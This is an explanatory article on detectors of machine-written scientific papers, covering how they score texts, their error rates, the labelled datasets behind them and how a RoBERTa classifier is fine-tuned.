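# Classifiers that detect machine-written scientific papers: how they are built, tested and used

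## What a detector of machine-written papers does

A detector of machine-written papers is a program that takes a text, such as an abstract or a whole manuscript, and returns a score or label indicating whether a machine wrote it. Editors and conference chairs use detectors to screen submissions and peer reviews. Researchers run them over large collections of papers to estimate how much of the literature comes from chatbots. Most current detectors are neural networks trained on examples, and are based on the same technology as the systems whose output they are meant to detect.

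That technology is the language model, a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) equates 100 tokens with about 70 English words. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detection, the probabilities after the word "President" are 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald", with the remainder spread over all the other tokens. To write, the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT produces its answers this way. The language model that produced a text is called that text's generator.

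A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, as a spam filter does with email. A detector is a classifier with two categories, human-written and machine-written, though some commercial products add a third, "mixed". The detector usually computes a score, then chooses the label by comparing that score with a threshold someone has set.

### From an abstract to a flag

For example, in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, Gao, Howard and colleagues took 50 abstracts from recent issues of five medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *JAMA* (*Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, 2023). They gave ChatGPT each title and asked for an abstract in the journal's style. Then they ran all 100 abstracts, real and generated, through the GPT-2 Output Detector, a free classifier from OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT.

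The detector splits an abstract into tokens and accepts at most 510 of them, so it ignores the rest of a longer abstract. A neural network turns the tokens into a score, the percentage "fake", which runs from 0.02% to 99.98%. The median generated abstract scored 99.98% and the median real one 0.02%. The detector flags a text as machine-written if its score is at or above a threshold. Gao and colleagues set the threshold at 1.46%, so the detector flags even an abstract that scores 2%.

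A quarter of the ChatGPT abstracts scored 12.73% or less, so a threshold of 50% would have missed all of those. The team set the threshold at 1.46% instead. The percentage does little more than rank texts by suspicion, and it is not the probability that a machine wrote the text. At this threshold, the detector flagged 86% of the generated abstracts and 6% of the real ones. That accuracy is something of a best case, because the team chose the threshold after seeing the scores, as the value that best separated these particular abstracts. Four members of the team, who knew to expect a mixture, did worse by eye, identifying 68% of the generated abstracts and wrongly suspecting 14% of the real ones.

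Any test of this kind produces four counts. The counts below are invented examples for a journal that receives 1,000 submissions, 200 of them machine-written.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 8 (false positives) | 792 (true negatives) | 800 |
| Machine-written | 180 (true positives) | 20 (misses) | 200 |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 8 of 800, or 1%. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the miss rate. Medical papers call the true positive rate "sensitivity" and use "specificity" for 100% minus the false positive rate. Raising the threshold tends to lower both the true and false positive rates, so it usually means fewer false accusations but more misses.

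The chance that a flagged author is innocent differs from both rates because it also depends on how many submissions are machine-written. In the table that chance is 8 in 188, about 4%. If only 10 of the 1,000 submissions were machine-written, the same detector would flag 9 of them along with about 10 human-written ones, and about half of its flags would be wrong. Even a small false positive rate produces many wrong flags when a detector checks many texts. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gathered more than 75,000 peer reviews in 2025. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, calculate that at this scale a false positive rate of 0.1% can mean 75 wrongful accusations of misconduct.

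### Trained classifiers and zero-shot detectors

The GPT-2 Output Detector is a trained classifier. Its developers fine-tuned an existing language model, which means that they trained it further, in this case on texts labelled "human" or "machine". A zero-shot detector uses no labelled examples. It uses a language model without further training to measure how predictable a text is. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) state the underlying hypothesis in *Fast-DetectGPT*: a language model leans towards statistically likely words because it has learned how people write collectively, whereas an individual chooses words for a meaning and a purpose.

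The basic measure of predictability is perplexity. Its logarithm is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Predictable text has low perplexity. But a detector that uses perplexity alone easily makes mistakes, because it has the text and not the prompt behind it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a higher perplexity than the average human text because those two words rarely appear together, so a detector relying on perplexity would have classified it as human-written.

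Their own detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second language model closely related to the first. It computes

score = log-perplexity of the text ÷ log-cross-perplexity,

where the cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions for each next token are to the other model. An odd topic pushes both quantities up, so the ratio stays low if a machine chose the words. Here a low score is the suspicious one. Human text averages around 1, the threshold is 0.901, and the capybara passage came out at 0.73. On news articles, stories and student essays Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false positive rate of 0.01%. None of those is a scientific paper.

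Fast-DetectGPT needs no second model, though it can use one. At each position in the text it compares the token that is there with tokens that the model would have drawn in its place, given the same preceding words. The score is

*d* = (log *p*(text) − *μ*) ÷ *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the substitute tokens, 10,000 draws of them by default. Bao and colleagues found values around 3 for machine-written passages and close to 0 for human ones. In other words, the machine's choices were about three standard deviations more probable than a random draw from the same model.

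Predictability is an imperfect sign of machine authorship. The US Constitution gets a Binoculars score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, because it appears so often in the training data of language models that they have more or less memorised it. Hans and colleagues tried 11 famous texts, and Binoculars classified three as machine-written. They accept this result because Binoculars measures how likely it is that a similar language model could have produced the text, and a model could well produce the Constitution.

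Unlike the other two methods, watermarking hides a statistical pattern in the text as the model writes it, so the operator needs full control over the generator.

### From SCIgen to ChatGPT

Machine-written papers existed before language models could write well. In 2005, graduate students at MIT built SCIgen, a program that uses a hand-written grammar to assemble random computer science papers, with graphs and citations. Their aim, according to their project page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, was to "maximize amusement, rather than coherence". They submitted two papers generated by the program to a conference they suspected of having very low standards, and one was accepted.

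Other people used SCIgen in earnest, and in 2014 publishers withdrew more than 120 of its papers. Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist who had built a website for checking suspect papers, told Nature that they were "quite easy to spot". SCIgen uses a fixed grammar, which gives its papers a characteristic vocabulary that a program can search for. Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, reported 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. Their detector's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 83.6%. Publishers had formally retracted 12 of the papers and silently removed 34, but were still offering the other 197, sometimes for sale, without any warning.

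Language models don't write from a fixed stock of sentences that a detector could search for. When OpenAI released its GPT-2 models in 2019, it tested various classifiers on their output. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs was right 88% of the time on the smallest model's text and 74% of the time on the largest's, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it, raised accuracy on the largest model to about 95%. Gao and colleagues used this fine-tuned classifier, known as the GPT-2 Output Detector, three years later. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on a small model's text did badly on a larger model's, and inferred that detection would get harder as models grew.

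Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, later ran the detector on machine-written abstracts, introductions and peer reviews from ten scientific datasets. It caught 86% of the machine-written texts in one dataset and only 20% in another.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and, two months later, a new detector meant for text from many companies' models. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a set of deliberately challenging English texts, the classifier flagged 26% of the machine-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones, even though OpenAI had adjusted the threshold to keep false positives low. For the invented journal with 800 human-written and 200 machine-written submissions, those rates would mean 52 correct flags and 72 false ones. OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable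 below 1,000 characters, that it could be wrong with high confidence on texts unlike its training data, and that it should not be the main basis for a decision. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023, citing a "low rate of accuracy".

### Detectors in use now

Publishers went on to buy detectors from smaller companies. The American Association for Cancer Research screened 46,500 abstracts with a detector from Pangram Labs, a New York firm. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that 23% of the abstracts and 5% of the peer reviews that the association's journals received in 2024 contained text that probably came from a language model. Fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the association requires disclosure. Daniel Evanko, who works at the association and presented the study, concluded that journal policies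 on AI use "can have a limited impact".

NeurIPS rejected submissions to one of its 2026 tracks partly because of their Pangram scores. A full paper is too long for Pangram to score in one piece, so it splits the paper into short passages called windows and gives each a probability of containing AI-generated text. NeurIPS counts a window as flagged if its probability is above 0.75, and a paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. A flagged window can include human-written sentences, so the score doesn't measure how much of the text a machine wrote, and even a paper that scores 100% may be partly human-written.

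Pangram and GPTZero, both trained classifiers, are the commercial detectors that researchers have studied most. They are much better than the detector OpenAI withdrew. When Saha and colleagues tested them on peer reviews that a language model had written from the paper and a prompt alone, Pangram identified 98.3% and GPTZero 95.8%. Fast-DetectGPT, the best zero-shot detector in the test, identified 70%. On fully human reviews from 2017 or earlier, Pangram flagged none and GPTZero flagged 1%. Those old reviews are public, and the two companies may have trained on them, so their false positive rates here could be too low.

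In the same study, a language model tidied the grammar and flow of human-written reviews, with instructions not to change the content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of these reviews as "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%, though a human reviewer had read the paper and formed the opinions. The main limit of any such detector is that it classifies text by its wording, so it cannot establish who had the ideas, who ran the experiments or whether anyone checked the claims.

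A detector's result therefore depends largely on what the language model did to the wording. Text is AI-generated if a model wrote it from a title, a prompt or source material, with no human draft of the passage. It is AI-rewritten if a model substantially reworded a human draft, and AI-polished if the model only improved the grammar and flow and was meant to keep the content. If a chemist gives real results to a chatbot and submits the text it writes, that text is AI-generated. A good detector will probably flag it, but the flag doesn't indicate whether the chemistry is correct.

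ChatGPT fabricated the data in the abstracts it wrote for Gao and colleagues, but the numbers of patients were about the right size for each disease, large for hypertension and small for monkeypox. The detector caught most of those abstracts by their phrasing. It would most likely have missed a study with the same invented patients if a person had written it.

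## Collecting labelled papers to learn from

A trained detector learns whatever separates the texts labelled "human" in its training set from those labelled "machine". The people who build the set therefore decide what the detector will treat as machine writing, and those who built the main datasets made different choices.

*CHEAT* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows one abstract in three versions. The human original describes software that estimates how much of a terahertz signal the atmosphere absorbs between a satellite and the ground. ChatGPT wrote the second version from only the paper's title and keywords. This version is fluent and claims successful simulations and experiments, which ChatGPT must have guessed at. For the third version, ChatGPT was told to polish the human abstract. The result is tidier and reports the software's output for a particular frequency band and range of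 viewing angles. The dataset labels both ChatGPT versions as machine-written, although the polished one describes work that somebody did.

### What the label "machine" covers

The simplest machine text is an abstract written from a title. Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 200 words on each title and its keywords. *M4* (2023) introduced a dataset of the same name that contains abstracts written from titles and peer reviews written from a paper's title and abstract. A generator given only a title must invent the method and the results, so the detector is trained on the generator's version of a typical abstract.

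In *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023) added a completion task to their dataset, GPABench2. They gave ChatGPT the first half of an abstract's sentences and asked it to write the rest, at the length of the original second half. They also had ChatGPT polish whole abstracts sentence by sentence.

Paraphrasing usually changes more of the wording than polishing does, though the border between them is loose. *Nuanced Multi-class Detection of Machine-Generated Scientific Text*, by Zhang, Ge and Liu, gives an example in which a human abstract opens with "Towards building intelligent dialogue agents, there has been a growing interest" and ChatGPT's paraphrase opens with "In the pursuit of developing intelligent dialogue agents, a notable trend has emerged". The paraphrase keeps the argument and its order but replaces most of the phrasing, which makes it AI-rewritten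 text.

Other datasets mix human and machine passages within one text. Yu and colleagues took polished abstracts and put some of the human sentences back at random. *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (2024), a competition built on M4, included a task in which the detector has to find the point where a peer review changes from human to machine writing.

The publisher Elsevier labelled every word by its origin in a dataset built from 30,000 articles in ScienceDirect, its online library. *Overview of the DagPap24 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers* (Chamezopoulos, Herrmannova and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The team altered about a quarter of the text, choosing segments of 2,500 to 4,000 characters at random. ChatGPT paraphrased some segments, a small language model called T5-small summarised others at 80% to 120% of their original length, and a script replaced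 about 75% of the eligible words in the rest with random synonyms from a dictionary. In the sample record, characters 0 to 3,779 are labelled as human and the next 3,822 as ChatGPT's. The "machine" text in this dataset also includes the script's synonym replacements, a much older method that doesn't use a language model.

The kind of machine text used for training affects how well a detector handles other kinds. Liu and colleagues trained separate detectors on written, completed and polished abstracts, then tested each one on the other kinds. They scored them by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if the detector catches most of the machine texts and most of the texts it flags are machine-written. Detectors trained on polished abstracts scored about 0.98 or higher on written and completed ones. Detectors trained on abstracts written from titles did poorly on polished ones, scoring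 between 0.43 and 0.59 in one of the three fields.

The likely reason is that text written from a title is too easy to detect. When Liu and colleagues plotted the detector's internal representation of 2,000 abstracts of each kind, the title-written ones formed a dense cluster away from the human ones, while the polished ones were scattered among the human ones. A simple classifier using hand-made style features, such as the frequency of determiners and personal pronouns, also did well on title-written abstracts (F1 of at least 0.96) but much worse on polished ones (0.77 to 0.80). A detector trained only on title-written text can succeed by learning ChatGPT's default abstract style, which is much weaker in polished abstracts. Closing the gap takes little retraining, however. After its last layer was retrained on 2,000 examples of the new kind, every detector reached at least 0.97.

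Abstracts that mix human and machine text are harder to learn from. Yu and colleagues trained five detectors on each of their three kinds of abstract. All five perfectly separated human abstracts from those a machine wrote from a title, and almost perfectly from those a machine had polished. On mixed abstracts, a detector shown a random pair of one machine-labelled and one human abstract gave the machine-labelled one the higher score 53% to 88% of the time, depending on the underlying language model. Guessing would give 50%. Detectors do worse on mixed abstracts partly because a single label for the whole abstract is close to arbitrary when most of its sentences are the author's own.

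Polished text doesn't always make the better training set. In *AI vs. Human*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2023) follow the policy of the Association for Computational Linguistics in separating light use of a writing assistant, such as polishing, from deep use, such as drafting a section or proposing ideas. They consider light use acceptable, especially for authors writing in a second language, and see a risk of fraud in deep use. A detector whose "machine" examples include polished abstracts learns to flag light use as well as deep use. A conference that allows polishing may prefer a detector that doesn't flag it.

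Finer labels are one solution. Zhang and colleagues sort about 50,000 abstracts into four classes: human, paraphrased, summarised from the paper's introduction, and generated from the title. They adapted the idea from SynSciPass, an earlier dataset that labels each text by the type of tool that produced it. Their detector rarely confused human with machine text, and most of its errors were between the machine classes. Liu and colleagues also trained a four-way detector, with about 98.5% accuracy. But ChatGPT wrote all the machine text in both datasets from a small number of prompts, so the detectors may partly have learned features specific to those prompts. If an author asks for something between a polish and a paraphrase, the resulting text fits none of the classes.

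### Human texts from before ChatGPT

Nobody can prove that a person wrote an abstract unaided, so dataset builders mostly rely on dates. Abdalla, Malberg and colleagues (2023) present the IDMGSP dataset in *A Benchmark Dataset to Distinguish Human-Written and Machine-Generated Scientific Papers*. They excluded papers published after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Earlier text generators were worse and harder to access, so the team expects few, if any, of the remaining published papers to be machine-written.

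Other studies chose earlier cutoff dates to lower the risk of including machine-written text. *Detection of AI-generated Content in Scientific Abstracts* (Estevanell-Valladares, Picazo-Izquierdo and Mitkov, 2025) used only papers from before 2021. Liu and colleagues stopped at 2019 for computer science and physics, because some researchers had access to GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, from June 2020 and may have written with it.

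An early cutoff date makes the "human" label more reliable, but it leaves recent human writing out of the training data. The detector therefore isn't trained on human writing about recent topics, or on prose by authors who have spent several years reading chatbot output and may have picked up some of its vocabulary. Editors now have to judge papers by these authors. A later cutoff would include more recent prose, but also an unknown amount of machine text labelled "human".

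Papers labelled as machine-written can also be mislabelled if the builder collects suspicious papers instead of generating new ones. Elsevier's first competition set, DAGPap22, drew partly on work about "tortured phrases", the strange wording that results when software swaps standard terms for synonyms. Glazkova and Glazkov (2022), in *Detecting Generated Scientific Papers using an Ensemble of Transformer Models*, reproduce an excerpt that aims "to answer analysis of the past portrayals" of two economists, which probably means replying to criticism of earlier accounts. That wording is clearly abnormal, but Abdalla and colleagues object that DAGPap22 also labels retracted papers as machine-generated. Journals retract papers for many reasons, and a person may well have written some of these.

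### Pairing each abstract with a generated one

If the human abstracts in a training set were all about physics and the machine abstracts all about medicine, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising the subject. Builders prevent this by giving the generator material from the papers the human abstracts come from, so that each human abstract has a machine counterpart on the same topic.

The generator's input varies widely. For M4 and the "written" part of GPABench2, it was the title. Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, the first ten pages of each paper and asked for an abstract covering the problem, the method and the main findings. They left out papers with too little text. Supplying the paper's text is closer to what a busy author might do, and the generated abstract can report the real results. It then shares much of its terminology and some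 of its phrasing with the original abstract, so the detector has to rely on style.

The prompt also affects how easy machine-written text is to detect. DAGPap22 included abstracts generated by GPT-3, by a similar open model called GPT-Neo and by a model made for summarising books. Ma and colleagues point out that its prompts named neither the paper's core topic nor the parts that an abstract should have, which made the results more likely to be faulty and easy to detect. Glazkova and Glazkov print one excerpt that is just the same sentence about Chinese coal mining, repeated. Chamezopoulos and colleagues later noticed that the summarising model often opened with a phrase like "This paper is focused on". Ma and colleagues took 2,500 human abstracts from medicine and computer science for their own set and put the expected structure into the prompt.

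Liu and colleagues wrote four prompts for each task to cover more ways of asking. One was a bare request, another named the discipline, a third told ChatGPT to act as an expert author, and the last added detailed instructions. With three tasks, each human abstract in GPABench2 has twelve machine counterparts. A detector trained on three of the prompts did nearly as well on the fourth, so the wording seems to matter much less than whether the prompt asks for writing or polishing.

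Both generated and human text can contain traces that reveal their source, so they need cleaning before training. ChatGPT often began its answers with "Abstract:" even when Zhang and colleagues told it not to, so they removed the word to stop the detector relying on it. Abdalla and colleagues had to extract human-written introductions and conclusions from PDF files, which often goes wrong with two-column pages. To check that detectors weren't just recognising the extraction method, they prepared 4,000 extra human papers with a different one. Cleaning can miss some traces. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that line breaks alone are enough to identify most of the human abstracts in M4.

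### Keeping pairs together when splitting the data

Before training, the builder sets part of the data aside as a test set. Paired abstracts need care at this step. If the human abstract on terahertz absorption goes into the training set and its polished version into the test set, the detector may learn to connect the technical terms they share with the label "human". It could then misjudge the polished version because of those terms, regardless of its style.

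The error can also inflate the detector's score. In GPABench2, a detector trained on eleven machine versions of an abstract might recognise the twelfth by its topic. Either way, the test partly measures how well the detector has memorised particular papers, which doesn't help it classify new submissions.

Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues therefore split their data by title. They kept only titles with exactly one human and one machine abstract, and put 80% of the titles in each field in the training set and 20% in the test set. They also checked that both abstracts for every title were in the same set.

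Abdalla and colleagues ruled out leaks between counterparts in a different way. The titles in IDMGSP all come from real papers, but no title appears on both the human and the machine side. The drawback is that the two sides match in topic only on average. Zhang and colleagues used no paper as the source for more than one kind of machine text.

The effect of a careless split on test scores is less clear. M4 stores each human abstract five times, once for every generator, so a random split puts copies of the same text in both the training and test sets. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy kept near-identical texts together, the average F1 of their detectors fell by only 0.005 or 0.006. But a human abstract and its generated counterpart aren't near-identical, so this result doesn't show the effect of separating them. Splitting by title takes little extra work, so there is little reason not to do it.

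### The main datasets

The best-documented collection of AI-rewritten passages is the one Yin and Wang (2025) built for their detector, Sci-SpanDet, in *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration*. They had several families of language models polish, paraphrase or rewrite human scientific texts in eight disciplines, and marked which stretches a model had changed. For one test, they graded the changes from light (up to 10%) to extreme (over 30%).

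In the table below, the counts for M4 and the two competitions that extended it, SemEval-2024 and COLING-2025, come from Voznyuk and Grabovoy.

| Dataset | Unit of text and fields | Size | Generators | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGPap22 (2022) | Excerpts averaging 157 words | 5,350 for training (1,686 human, 3,664 machine), 21,403 for testing | GPT-3, GPT-Neo, summarising and paraphrasing tools | Human or machine |
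| IDMGSP (2023) | Abstract, introduction and conclusion of arXiv papers | 16,000 human papers; 8,000 human and 8,000 machine introductions in the part that Voznyuk and Grabovoy checked | SCIgen, GPT-2, GPT-3, Galactica, ChatGPT | Human or machine, plus a co-written test set |
| CHEAT (2023) | Computer science abstracts | 15,395 human, 35,304 machine | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Human, generated, polished, mixed |
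| GPABench2 (2023) | Abstracts in computer science, physics, and humanities and social sciences | 150,000 human, 2.235 million machine | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Human, written, completed, polished |
| M4, scientific parts (2023) | arXiv abstracts; peer reviews | 15,000 human and 15,000 machine; 2,930 and 2,930 | ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), Cohere, Dolly v2, Flan-T5 | Human or machine |
| SemEval-2024, scientific parts | arXiv abstracts; peer reviews | 15,498 human and 11,999 machine; 2,357 and 9,374 | ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), Cohere, Dolly | Human or machine; a separate task on where the author changes |
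| COLING-2025, scientific parts | arXiv abstracts; peer reviews | 22,484 human and 30,684 machine; 3,300 and 16,169 | As SemEval-2024, plus GPT-4, GPT-4o and BLOOMZ; for abstracts also Llama 3, Gemma and Mixtral | Human or machine |
| DAGPap24 (2024) | Text of ScienceDirect articles in several fields | 30,000 articles | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), T5-small, synonym script | One label per word |
| GPT-4.1 pairs (2025) | Abstracts in 12 fields | About 157,000 human and 138,000 machine words | GPT-4.1 | Human or machine |
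| Sci-SpanDet set (2025) | Passages of papers in eight disciplines | 100,000 samples | GPT, Qwen, DeepSeek and LLaMA models | Human and machine stretches within a text |

The sizes of these sets are a poor guide to their variety. M4's 15,000 human abstracts are really about 3,000, each stored five times, and *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, counts only 586 distinct human peer reviews. GPABench2 is by far the largest set, but all of its machine text comes from a single model. Its abstract gives a total of 2.8 million samples, while the counts in the paper add up to 2.385 million. The GPT-4.1 set is small, at roughly 800 to 1,000 pairs, estimated from the word count given by Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues and assuming 150 to 200 words per abstract.

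The authors suggest that their detectors may have used the machine abstracts' greater length as a clue, but by their own figures the human abstracts contain more words in 11 of the 12 fields. Length could still be a clue, but in those fields a shorter abstract would suggest machine writing.

The sets from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because they contain no text from GPT-4o, DeepSeek or later models. DAGPap22 predates ChatGPT. The ChatGPT text in CHEAT, GPABench2 and DAGPap24 all comes from the GPT-3.5 generation. IDMGSP used the December 2022 release of ChatGPT to write papers from titles, and its newest generator, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, to paraphrase human sections for the co-written papers. M4 includes some GPT-4 text, but not in its abstracts or peer reviews.

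COLING-2025 added GPT-4o and several open models, and the two 2025 sets added GPT-4.1, Qwen and DeepSeek. No set in the table lists Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini as a generator, and none contains text from a model released in 2026. The older sets are still useful for comparing training methods under equal conditions, but they are weak evidence of how well a classifier would work on a paper submitted today.

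Elsevier's experience suggests that labelled datasets have problems besides age. The best teams scored above 99% on DAGPap22, so the organisers changed the generators and labelled individual words instead of whole excerpts. The top four teams still scored above 99% on the resulting dataset, DAGPap24. Chamezopoulos and colleagues took this as a sign that representative training data is difficult to build, since detecting machine-written science remained hard in their own work at Elsevier. That seems right, because the three alteration methods each leave their own traces, and a detector can learn those without learning much about machine writing in general.

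All the machine passages in the Sci-SpanDet set started as human text, so a detector trained on it alone learns to find rewriting but gets no examples of a model writing from scratch.

### What the datasets leave out

Hardly any of this material consists of full papers. Liu and colleagues explain that copyright restricts the full text of many papers and that scraping is not allowed even for open-access ones. Abdalla and colleagues explain that text is difficult to extract from PDFs and that using full papers takes a lot of computing. DAGPap24 starts from full articles, but its machine text consists of altered segments scattered through them. Yin and Wang also tested their detector on paragraphs from methods, results and discussion sections, which few other datasets include.

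Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write 90,000 introductions, background sections and conclusions, and their detector, trained on abstracts, caught more than 99.9% of them. They had no human-written sections for comparison, so the experiment measures the true positive rate but not the false positive rate. A detector that flagged every section as machine-written would have done just as well.

The scientific material is also almost entirely in English. All ten scientific collections that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined are English-only, and so are the GPT-4.1 pairs. M4 covers seven languages, but its texts in the other six come from sources such as Wikipedia, news sites and question-and-answer pages. An editor of a Spanish or Chinese journal therefore couldn't use these datasets to check whether a detector trained on English abstracts also works on papers in the journal's language.

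The last gap is that none of the datasets in the table contains text that an author and a model wrote together over many exchanges. In nearly all of them, the generator gets one request and returns one text, or one section at a time. A researcher may instead ask for a draft, reject half of it, paste in a paragraph of their own, ask for a shorter version and then edit the result by hand. For a small part of GPABench2's extra test data, ChatGPT criticised its own answers before giving a final version, but no author took part. IDMGSP's co-written papers combine original sections with sections that ChatGPT paraphrased, each in a single step. It also isn't obvious what label a text written over many exchanges should have.

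## Training a language model to classify papers

Builders of detectors usually start with a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, because a few thousand labelled abstracts are far too few to teach a model English. They add a small component that outputs a score, then fine-tune the combined model on their labelled papers.

The usual starting point is still RoBERTa, the model behind the GPT-2 Output Detector. RoBERTa is an encoder, a language model that processes a whole passage at once. Its developers trained it to guess hidden tokens in ordinary text from the words on both sides. A model that does this well has learned a good deal about grammar and word choice, which a detector can use.

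### From an abstract to a probability

A program called a tokenizer splits the abstract into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rare technical term may take several.

RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens, or about 360 English words. Two of those tokens mark the beginning and end of the text, so the GPT-2 Output Detector accepts 510 tokens of text. Most abstracts fit within this limit, but with a full paper, the detector would process little more than the abstract and the opening of the introduction.

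The encoder then represents each token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in RoBERTa-base, the smaller standard version. Each of its 12 layers recalculates every token's vector using the vectors of all the others, so "cell" ends up with different numbers in a paper on batteries than in one on tumours. The final vector of the start marker, which stands for no word, summarises the whole passage. Fine-tuning changes the encoder so that the summary vectors of human and machine texts move apart. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) uses animation to show human and machine documents separating progressively from layer to layer in Pangram's detector.

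The extra part is the classification layer. In its simplest form it multiplies each number in the summary vector *h* by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₇₆₈*h*₇₆₈ + *b*.

The score *z* can be any number, and a positive one points to a machine. The sigmoid function converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)).

For example, a score of 2.0 becomes a probability of 0.88. Many programs instead compute a score for each label and convert the difference between the two, which gives the same probability.

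### Learning from mistakes

At first the weights of the new layer are random, so its scores mean nothing. Training needs a measure of how wrong each one is, and the standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. It is −ln *p* if a machine wrote the text and −ln(1 − *p*) if a person did. For a score of 2.0 the loss is 0.13 if the text is machine-written and 2.13 if it is human. The loss grows quickly when the detector is confident and wrong:

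| Score *z* | Probability *p* | Loss if machine-written | Loss if human |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 6.00 |

Next, the training program works out how the loss would change if the score rose slightly. For the sigmoid and this loss, the answer is just *p* − *y*, where *y* is 1 for a machine text and 0 for a human one. At a score of 2.0 that is −0.12 for a machine text, a slight push upwards, and 0.88 for a human text, a push downwards about seven times as strong. Going back through the layers, the program calculates the same kind of slope for every weight in the network and updates each one:

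new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope.

The learning rate, a small number, sets the size of each step. After thousands of steps, most human texts get negative scores and most machine texts get positive ones. A machine-written text that already scores 6.0 has a slope close to zero, so it barely changes the detector.

### A complete recipe

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, describe their training method in enough detail for others to copy. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018 and produced all the machine-written text by having 23 language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one. A model first reduced the abstract to a list of key points, then expanded the list into a new abstract. They left out Anthropic's Claude models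 because of the company's rules on how customers may use its output.

They kept the 3,955 papers for which all 23 rewrites had succeeded, and fine-tuned a separate detector for each language model.

| Setting | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | RoBERTa-base, 125 million weights | Brings knowledge of English, and is small enough to retrain hundreds of times |
| Input | First 512 tokens | The encoder's limit |
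| Training texts | 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each | Equal numbers, so that the detector gains nothing by favouring one label |
| Evaluation texts | The other 791 papers | Keeps every version of a paper on one side of the split |
| Epochs | 4 | The number of passes through the training texts; too few leave the detector undertrained, too many let it memorise them |
| Batch size | 8 | Averages the slopes of eight texts before each update, so that one odd abstract has less influence |
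| Optimizer | AdamW | Adapts the step for each weight to its recent slopes, and keeps weights from growing too large |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 (2 × 10⁻⁵), falling in a straight line | Small steps preserve what RoBERTa already knows, and even smaller ones at the end let the weights settle |
| Repetitions | 10 random splits | Shows how much the result depends on which papers were in the training set |

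The 6,328 training texts make 791 batches of eight, so four epochs take 3,164 updates, which is a small training run by current standards. Glazkova and Glazkov used almost the same settings four years earlier for their entry in the DAGPap22 competition, with the same optimizer and learning rate but three epochs and a batch size of 16.

Nakajima and Mizuno got their PNAS abstracts from databases that simplify typography, so the human texts had straight quotation marks and subscripts written as in "CO(2)". The language models' rewrites had curved quotation marks, proper dashes and formatting codes. So that the classifier could not rely on these differences, Nakajima and Mizuno converted all the texts to the plain forms, which changed 46% of the rewrites and 17% of the human abstracts.

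They also set aside 30,925 human-written abstracts from papers that no detector had trained on, and used them only to choose thresholds. They set each detector's threshold so that 1% of these abstracts scored above it.

With this recipe, the median detector caught 99.9% of rewrites by the language model whose output it was trained on, although some detectors failed badly on newer models. More training data doesn't necessarily improve a detector. For a detector meant to cover all 23 models, the team drew one rewrite per paper at random from the 23. When they instead used every available rewrite without changing the optimizer, learning rate or number of epochs, the results varied erratically between splits, perhaps because settings that suit 6,000 texts don't suit ten times as many.

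### Counting words

A detector can also work without a neural network, using only the words in a paper and ignoring their order. The simplest version, logistic regression, applies the weighted sum and the sigmoid directly to word counts, with one weight for each word. It trains in seconds on a laptop, and its user can look up how much a word such as "delve" added to a paper's score.

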